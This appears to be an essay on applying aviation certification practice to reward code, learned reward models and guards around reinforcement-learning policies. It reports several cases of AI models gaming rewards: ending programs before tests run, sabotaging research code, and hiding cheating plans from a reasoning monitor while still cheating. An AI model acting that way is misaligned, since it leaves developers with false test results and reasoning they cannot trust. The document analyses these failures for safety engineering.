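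Lean comes closest to a usable process for handling exceptions. Some proofs rely on fast calculations by compiled code, which Lean's kernel cannot check. Earlier versions covered all such calculations with one general axiom. Since version 4.29.0, the standard commands create a separate axiom for each calculation, so a reviewer can see every exception and decide which ones to accept. Lean does not require the written justification and approval that a MISRA deviation needs.

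## Where the certification argument fails for learning systems

Suppose a team writes the robot's distance reward in SCADE, turns it into C with the qualified generator and compiles the C with CompCert. A certifier can then follow the task through six forms, much as with the spoiler requirement:

1. *Intention*: the robot reaches the goal without hitting anything.
2. *Written requirement*: at each step, the reward is the previous distance to the goal minus the current one.
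3. *Reward code*: the SCADE program.
4. *Object code*: the machine instructions that compute the reward.
5. *Policy*: a neural network that the training procedure adjusts until it earns a high total reward.
6. *Behaviour*: what the robot does in the building where it works.

The steps from item 2 to item 4 can be about as reliable here as in an aircraft. But an aircraft runs item 4 in flight, whereas the robot runs item 5 and the reward code stays on the training computers.

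### Training does not translate the reward

The CompCert compiler comes with a proof of correct translation, but nobody has a comparable theorem for training. At best, a successful run shows that the policy scores well in the situations it encountered during training. Two policies that act alike in all those situations get the same score under any reward code, even if they act differently elsewhere, so no proof about the reward code can determine which of the two training will produce.

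*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes a policy trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the policy still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end.

The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But getting the coin and going to the right-hand end required the same moves in every training level, so the reward could not distinguish between the two goals. The failure became much rarer when the researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, without changing the reward code.

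Shah and colleagues at DeepMind reported a similar result the same year. Their system had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and during training it shared the world with a player that knew the order. The system learned to follow that player. When the researchers replaced the player with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the system still followed it and collected penalties.

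The committee writing the aviation standard for machine learning lists the gaps in current certification in a set of slides for the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). One gap is that the low-level design a machine develops "is not directly traceable to functional needs".

A team that tried to close the gap by qualifying the whole training procedure as a tool would lack an exact specification to check it against. The procedure's output becomes part of the product, so for level A software the procedure would need qualification at TQL-1, like SCADE's code generator. That generator's developers could state exactly which C program each SCADE program should become, but the only general requirement available for training is that the policy should score highly, which the CoinRun policy did.

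The alternative is to check the policy itself. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If the same principle applies to training, a fault in the reward code wastes a training run but need not reach the aircraft. The certification argument then depends entirely on verifying the policy.

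Proof can establish some properties of small networks. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) examined 45 networks, each with 300 units, from ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Their tool proved some properties for all inputs in a given range and found counterexamples to others. A language model has billions of weights, and most of what people want from it has not been expressed as a formula that could be proved.

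### Inputs that the policy searches for

An aircraft's designers know roughly which wheel speeds and sensor readings its software will receive, whereas reward code receives whatever the policy produces, and training shifts the policy toward higher scores.

Suppose a faulty grader gives one kind of wrong answer a score of 1, while other attempts average 0.5. At first the model gives this kind of answer once in a million attempts, so a thousand tests drawn from its typical attempts have about a 0.1% chance of including one. A fault this rare in a brake controller would still affect only one use in a million, even years later.

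Training does not leave the frequency alone. In a simple model, each update multiplies the probability of every behaviour by e to the power of its reward and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The ratio of faulty answers to others therefore grows by a factor of e^0.5, about 1.65, at each update. After k updates it reaches 1 when

10⁻⁶ × e^(0.5k) = 1

which gives k = 27.6. After 28 updates, more than half of the model's answers exploit the fault.

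Training can reinforce only what the model has tried, so a model starts learning to exploit a fault in the reward code only after it first triggers that fault. If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering it, the chance of this happening within a million attempts is about 63%. A rare fault may therefore go unnoticed in a short training run, even though exploiting it would dominate the model's behavior in a longer one.

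Coverage measures are also weaker evidence of correctness for reward code. Xin's mathematics grader, which accepted 10,001 when the right answer was 10,000, made its decision with a single comparison, so one accepted answer and one rejected answer are enough for full MC/DC. Avionics developers combine coverage with tests written from detailed requirements and assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones, but optimisation selects for inputs where that assumption is false.

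Developers have seen this in training many times. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a reasoning model had learned to end programs before all the tests ran, which its environment counted as success. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model learned similar tricks in programming environments Anthropic had used for real training, although researchers had first given the model documents describing them. The model then also misbehaved in unrelated tests, including by sabotaging research code. The 2026 reports on *Avalon-M1* and *LongCat-Flash-Prover* describe many other ways agents earned rewards without doing the task.

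A proof over all inputs still holds, because it doesn't depend on how often each input occurs. If GNATprove shows that a reward never exceeds 1, no policy can reach an input that makes the reward exceed 1.

The assumptions behind the proof become the weak point instead. In the SPARK section's example, a loose cable broke an assumption about the speed. In a vehicle this happens by accident, but if a policy could earn reward by loosening the cable, training would push it to do so. A team that proves its reward code should therefore list every assumption about the inputs and check whether the policy's actions could make any of them false. Aircraft certification has no equivalent step, because an aircraft's actuators aren't optimized in a way that could lead them to corrupt the software's inputs.

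### A requirement with nothing to check it against

Under DO-178C, a reviewer checks the code against requirements that someone wrote beforehand and that other engineers have checked against the needs of the aircraft. Many reward programs have no such requirements. An engineer writes a formula based on an idea of the task, watches what the trained system does, and changes the formula. If the team then copies the formula into a SPARK contract, the proof will succeed, but it will show only that the copy is correct.

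A small calculation shows how much a formula can hide. Suppose a driving reward gives 100 points for completing a 10-kilometre trip, takes away 1,000 for a crash and gives 0 for staying parked. If the car crashes on a share p of its trips, driving earns more than parking when

100(1 − p) − 1,000p > 0

or p < 1/11. The crash penalty looks heavy, yet this reward prefers a car that crashes once in every 12 trips to one that never leaves the garage.

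In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Knox and colleagues applied this kind of test to published research. For nine reward functions, they could calculate the crash rate at which driving and not driving became equally good. In all nine, that rate was at least as high as their estimate for legally drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. These were research projects in simulation, and nobody proposed to put the cars on a road. But reviewers could have found the flaw before any training, using only the formulas and the crash rate of real drivers.

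The safety review of derived requirements, a practice from avionics, would be useful for reward code. The `max` in the earlier distance example was a derived requirement, and so are most bonuses and weights in a reward. If someone other than the programmer had to approve each one, with a written reason and a calculation like the one above, a team would probably catch some bad ones. But the reviewer would still be comparing the reward with an intention that exists only in people's heads.

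### Rewards that are themselves learned

Many rewards for language models contain no formula for the task. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a neural network called a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer. In another, experts write a *rubric*, a list of criteria such as "explains the main risk without exaggerating it", and a second language model marks each answer against the rubric.

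A programmer could write a reward model's arithmetic in MISRA C. It consists of multiplications and additions in loops of fixed length, without recursion, so its memory use and running time are easy to calculate. The code would comply with the standard, and a tool could show that no array index is out of range. Neither result would establish whether the model scores good answers above bad ones, because that depends on the weights, which no written requirement covers.

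Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a system optimises such a reward, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models on its judgements and optimised answers against the smaller ones. In the simplest method, they generated n answers and kept the one that the small model scored highest. The true score followed the formula

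R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The true score rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls, although the small model's own score keeps rising. By the formula, the true score is back to its starting value at d = α/β. Larger reward models performed better, but the curve had the same shape.

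Language models that act as judges have cruder weaknesses. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao and colleagues found that several widely used judges often marked an answer correct when it was only a colon or a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." They noticed the problem when a training run collapsed because the model being trained had learned to write little besides such phrases.

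Restricted languages can still protect the code around a learned reward. A contract can keep the reference answer out of the feedback, and a range type can keep each score between 0 and 1. A sound analyser can show that the program adds up the rubric's weights without overflow. These checks are worthwhile, but they do not establish whether the learned model scores answers correctly, which the whole reward depends on.

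### Should objectives be restricted until engineers can analyse them?

Some researchers conclude that nobody should train a powerful system on an objective that cannot be analysed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a programme of this kind, which requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

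The best argument for this view is that optimisation weakens every kind of evidence except proof. Tests, audits and samples of behaviour all rely on the untested cases being like the tested ones. A proof does not need that assumption, but it does need an objective with exact semantics. There is also a precedent for giving up expressive power, since control engineers found ways to state their tasks within Lustre's limits, and airliners now fly with the resulting software. Perhaps reward designers have not found such ways because they work in Python, where they never had to look. If a goal has no analysable form, a supporter of restriction can reply that the team does not understand what it is asking for and should not ask a strong optimiser for it.

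Other researchers think that the goals that matter most cannot be written this way. Christiano and colleagues gave an early example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They used about 900 human comparisons of short video clips, which took less than an hour to make, to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. One of them spent two hours writing a reward by hand and got a less graceful backflip. People recognise a good backflip, a fair summary or a tactful reply much more reliably than they can define one.

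A theorem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) supports this position. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of the reward for each event times how often the event happens on average. Suppose the true value of a robot's work is +1 for each box it delivers and −5 for each vase it breaks, but the engineers leave out the vases to keep the reward simple. A change of policy that delivers one more box and breaks one more vase raises the simple reward by 1 and lowers the true value by 4.

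The theorem generalises this. If the system may adopt any policy, including random mixtures of actions, then either the simplified reward ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value, or the simplified reward ranks some policy above one that is better under the true reward. An objective that omits anything that matters can therefore be hacked, however carefully engineers have analysed it.

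Supporters of restriction have a partial answer, because the theorem assumes that the system can choose any possible policy. Skalse and colleagues also show that safe simplifications exist when the system can choose only from a finite set of policies. If something prevents the robot from going near the vases, a reward based on the boxes alone may be a good objective. The theorem also applies to learned rewards, which differ from the true value in ways that nobody has listed.

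The disagreement is then about whether training increases the error from what people leave out of a restricted objective faster than the error from what a learned reward gets wrong. To measure this, a team could choose a task with an expensive but trustworthy measure of success, such as a panel of experts or a physical result, and keep that measure out of training. It would train one group of policies on an objective in a restricted language and another on a learned reward, then plot the trustworthy score against the amount of training, as Gao and colleagues did. The labelling functions should count as part of the restricted objective. Otherwise, the team could put all the difficult judgements into a function called `is_helpful` and declare the rest analysable.

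Whether restricting the objective works will probably depend on the task. Lean's checker already shows that a restricted objective can work for proving stated theorems. For advising a patient or writing a summary, no one has yet produced a restricted objective to compare with the alternatives, so for now, advising developers to restrict the objective amounts to advising them not to train the system. That may sometimes be the right advice, but it needs a separate argument.

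The two positions also conflict less over limits than over goals, because a limit such as "never push with more than 5 newtons" is easy to write exactly even if a goal such as "help the patient" is not.

### What certifiers ask of learned components

Certifiers are writing rules for learned components, mostly for networks trained on labelled examples.

Among aviation regulators, EASA is furthest along on AI, having published its first regulatory proposal on the subject, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes it as technical guidance on trustworthy AI, in line with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Comments closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments and that a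 second proposal, applying the framework to particular areas of aviation, was still to come.

After that proposal, EASA released a draft third issue of its AI concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which a person may be remote or absent. Concept papers help prepare for future rules but are not binding.

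*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the paper's opening chapters, explains how EASA proposes to certify systems whose outputs cannot be traced to a line of requirements. Developers describe precisely the conditions for which they built the system, and this declared domain serves as a "proxy" for traceability. A certifier can then check whether the situation was within the declared limits and whether the training data represented those limits well.

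This substitute makes sense for a network that recognises runways. It also addresses the CoinRun failure, because a declared domain that included coins in other places would have shown that the training levels were inadequate. It helps less with reward code, because a developer who can declare the weather in which a drone will fly still can't predict which strange answers a model will submit to its grader.

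The industry standard for the same field, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is still a draft. The August 2025 slides gave June 2026 as the target for publication, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026. The first issue will cover only supervised learning in systems that stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. That excludes the spoiler software and anything else whose failure could directly cause a crash. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue, and EUROCAE lists a separate study, due on 30 June 2027, of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

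Carmakers have had ISO/PAS 8800 since December 2024. It covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and supplements ISO 26262. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full ISO standard. Its scope covers AI technology in mass-produced vehicles generally, which includes policies from reinforcement learning, but the scope does not mention reward code.

| Document | Status, December 2026 | Reinforcement learning | Binding rules for reward code |
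|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Proposed; comments closed in August | Included | None |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed; comments closed in March | Predates EASA's guidance on it | None |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft; publication due 31 December | Outside the first issue | None |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | Within its general scope | None |

University and defence guidance comes closer to the subject. The University of York advises developers who use reinforcement learning to show that their training mitigates reward hacking and harmful side effects. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, York's method for building safety arguments about machine learning, and applies it to a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without a collision. The UK MoD's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* explicitly covers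 reinforcement learning in command and control and in autonomous systems. York's advice has the right aim, but developers who follow it still have to decide what evidence would be enough.

The emphasis on data is reasonable for supervised learning, where labels specify what the network should do, but in reinforcement learning the reward specifies this. EASA told the same conference of regulators that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". By that reasoning, reward code should have at least the controls that the drafts apply to labels: a record of its origin, an independent check and control of every change.

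### A restricted language for trained networks

Certifiers have one language project for machine learning, and it concerns the step after training. Developers usually train a network with one set of software and run it with another. They often transfer it in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a file format that stores the network's weights and describes the network as a graph of standard operations, such as matrix multiplication.

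The software that runs a neural network may alter it, for example by replacing its numbers with less precise ones that a specialized chip can process faster. Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023), in *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, accept this for mainstream uses but call it "a blocking point for highly safety-critical applications".

Even the result of a matrix multiplication can depend on the order in which the program adds the products, because computer arithmetic rounds after each addition. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 disappears in rounding, but subtracting first gives 1. If a file format doesn't specify the order, two correct programs can compute different outputs from the same file. C has the same problem when it doesn't specify which of two sensors a program reads first.

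A working group called SONNX is defining a safety-related *profile* of ONNX, a language subset like those used for C. For each operation, the group writes a description in words, mathematics and examples, lists the profile's added restrictions, and derives a formal specification that a tool can check. *SONNX* (Jenn, 2026), a paper given at an electronic design conference, presents the group's aims and first results. The profile is still in development, and no certification standard requires it yet.

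A precise format also needs trustworthy tools to read and write it. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. The engineers call SONNX promising, but say its practical value depends on qualified import tools and code generators. For now, they use ordinary ONNX to hand over the trained network, redesign its calculations in SCADE and copy the weights across with a Python script.

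This repairs the chain from the trained network to the machine code. A reinforcement learning policy or a learned reward model could take the same route, because the format doesn't depend on how the weights were produced. For the same reason, the profile provides no evidence that the weights are good. It guarantees only that the helicopter or robot will run exactly the policy that training produced, even if that policy is flawed, like the one that runs past the coin.

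### Certifying a guard around the policy

If nobody can certify the policy, a team can instead certify a *guard*, a simpler component between the policy and the machine that checks each proposed action and substitutes a safe one when necessary. Rushby's monitor for aircraft software works this way, and the American standards body ASTM has published a practice, F3269, for using such guards to contain aircraft functions too complex to verify.

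Take a robot moving towards a wall at speed v. Its controller acts every T seconds, the policy can accelerate it by at most A, and the brakes can slow it by b. If the policy acts for one more step and the robot then brakes, it travels at most

vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/2b

With v = 2 metres per second, T = 0.1 seconds, A = 1 and b = 2 metres per second squared, this comes to 0.2 + 0.005 + 1.1025, or about 1.31 metres. The guard lets the policy act if the wall is further away than that, and otherwise applies the brakes.

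A proof that the robot never hits the wall needs only one step of induction. Suppose that braking now would stop the robot in time. If the guard lets the policy act, it has checked that braking will still work at the next step. If the guard brakes, the robot is already on a path that stops in time. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it holds for every policy, including one that training has pushed to look for gaps. The guard is a few lines of loop-free arithmetic that engineers could write in SCADE or prove in SPARK.

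Aviation rules already give credit for such arrangements. Under ARP4754A, the guideline for aircraft systems, a function whose failure would be catastrophic can combine one part developed to level A with a sufficiently independent part developed to level C. The guard could be the level A part and the policy the level C part. That would appear to fit the limit in the ED-324 draft, once the standard accepts reinforcement learning. The essay on EASA's concept paper describes a related idea for operations without a person present, in which an independent oversight system does the monitoring a human would have done.

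This guard depends on a stationary wall, working brakes and a distance reading that the policy cannot falsify. It also needs a safe action to fall back on. A robot on the floor can stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so its guard must hand over to a simpler controller, which the team must also certify. A cautious guard also reduces performance, since it will sometimes brake when the policy's plan was good.

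The guard prevents collisions but does not ensure that the robot does its task. A robot that collects reward by moving back and forth between 3 metres and 2 metres from the wall never gets close enough for the guard to intervene. This may be acceptable for a warehouse robot, because the certifier cares about collisions and the owner will soon notice that no boxes arrive. When a system's purpose is to give good answers, a safe failure to do the task is harder to notice.

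Teams also have to decide whether the guard is active during training. If it is, the policy may learn to drive at the wall and leave the braking to the guard. A small penalty for each intervention discourages this. The penalty is harmless if the guard has been proved to catch every bad action, but dangerous if the guard misses some, because the policy can learn to evade it. In similar experiments in 2025, OpenAI used a language model to read another model's written reasoning and penalised any plan to cheat. The trained model learned to keep such plans out of its reasoning and went on cheating. A fallible monitor is more useful if its outputs are never part of the reward.

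For language models, the condition is hard to state. No formula separates harmful advice from useful advice the way 1.31 metres separates braking from driving on. Simple guards do work for limiting what a model can access. In the *Avalon-M1* tasks where agents downloaded the official fix from GitHub, blocking the network connection would have stopped them without requiring a definition of cheating.
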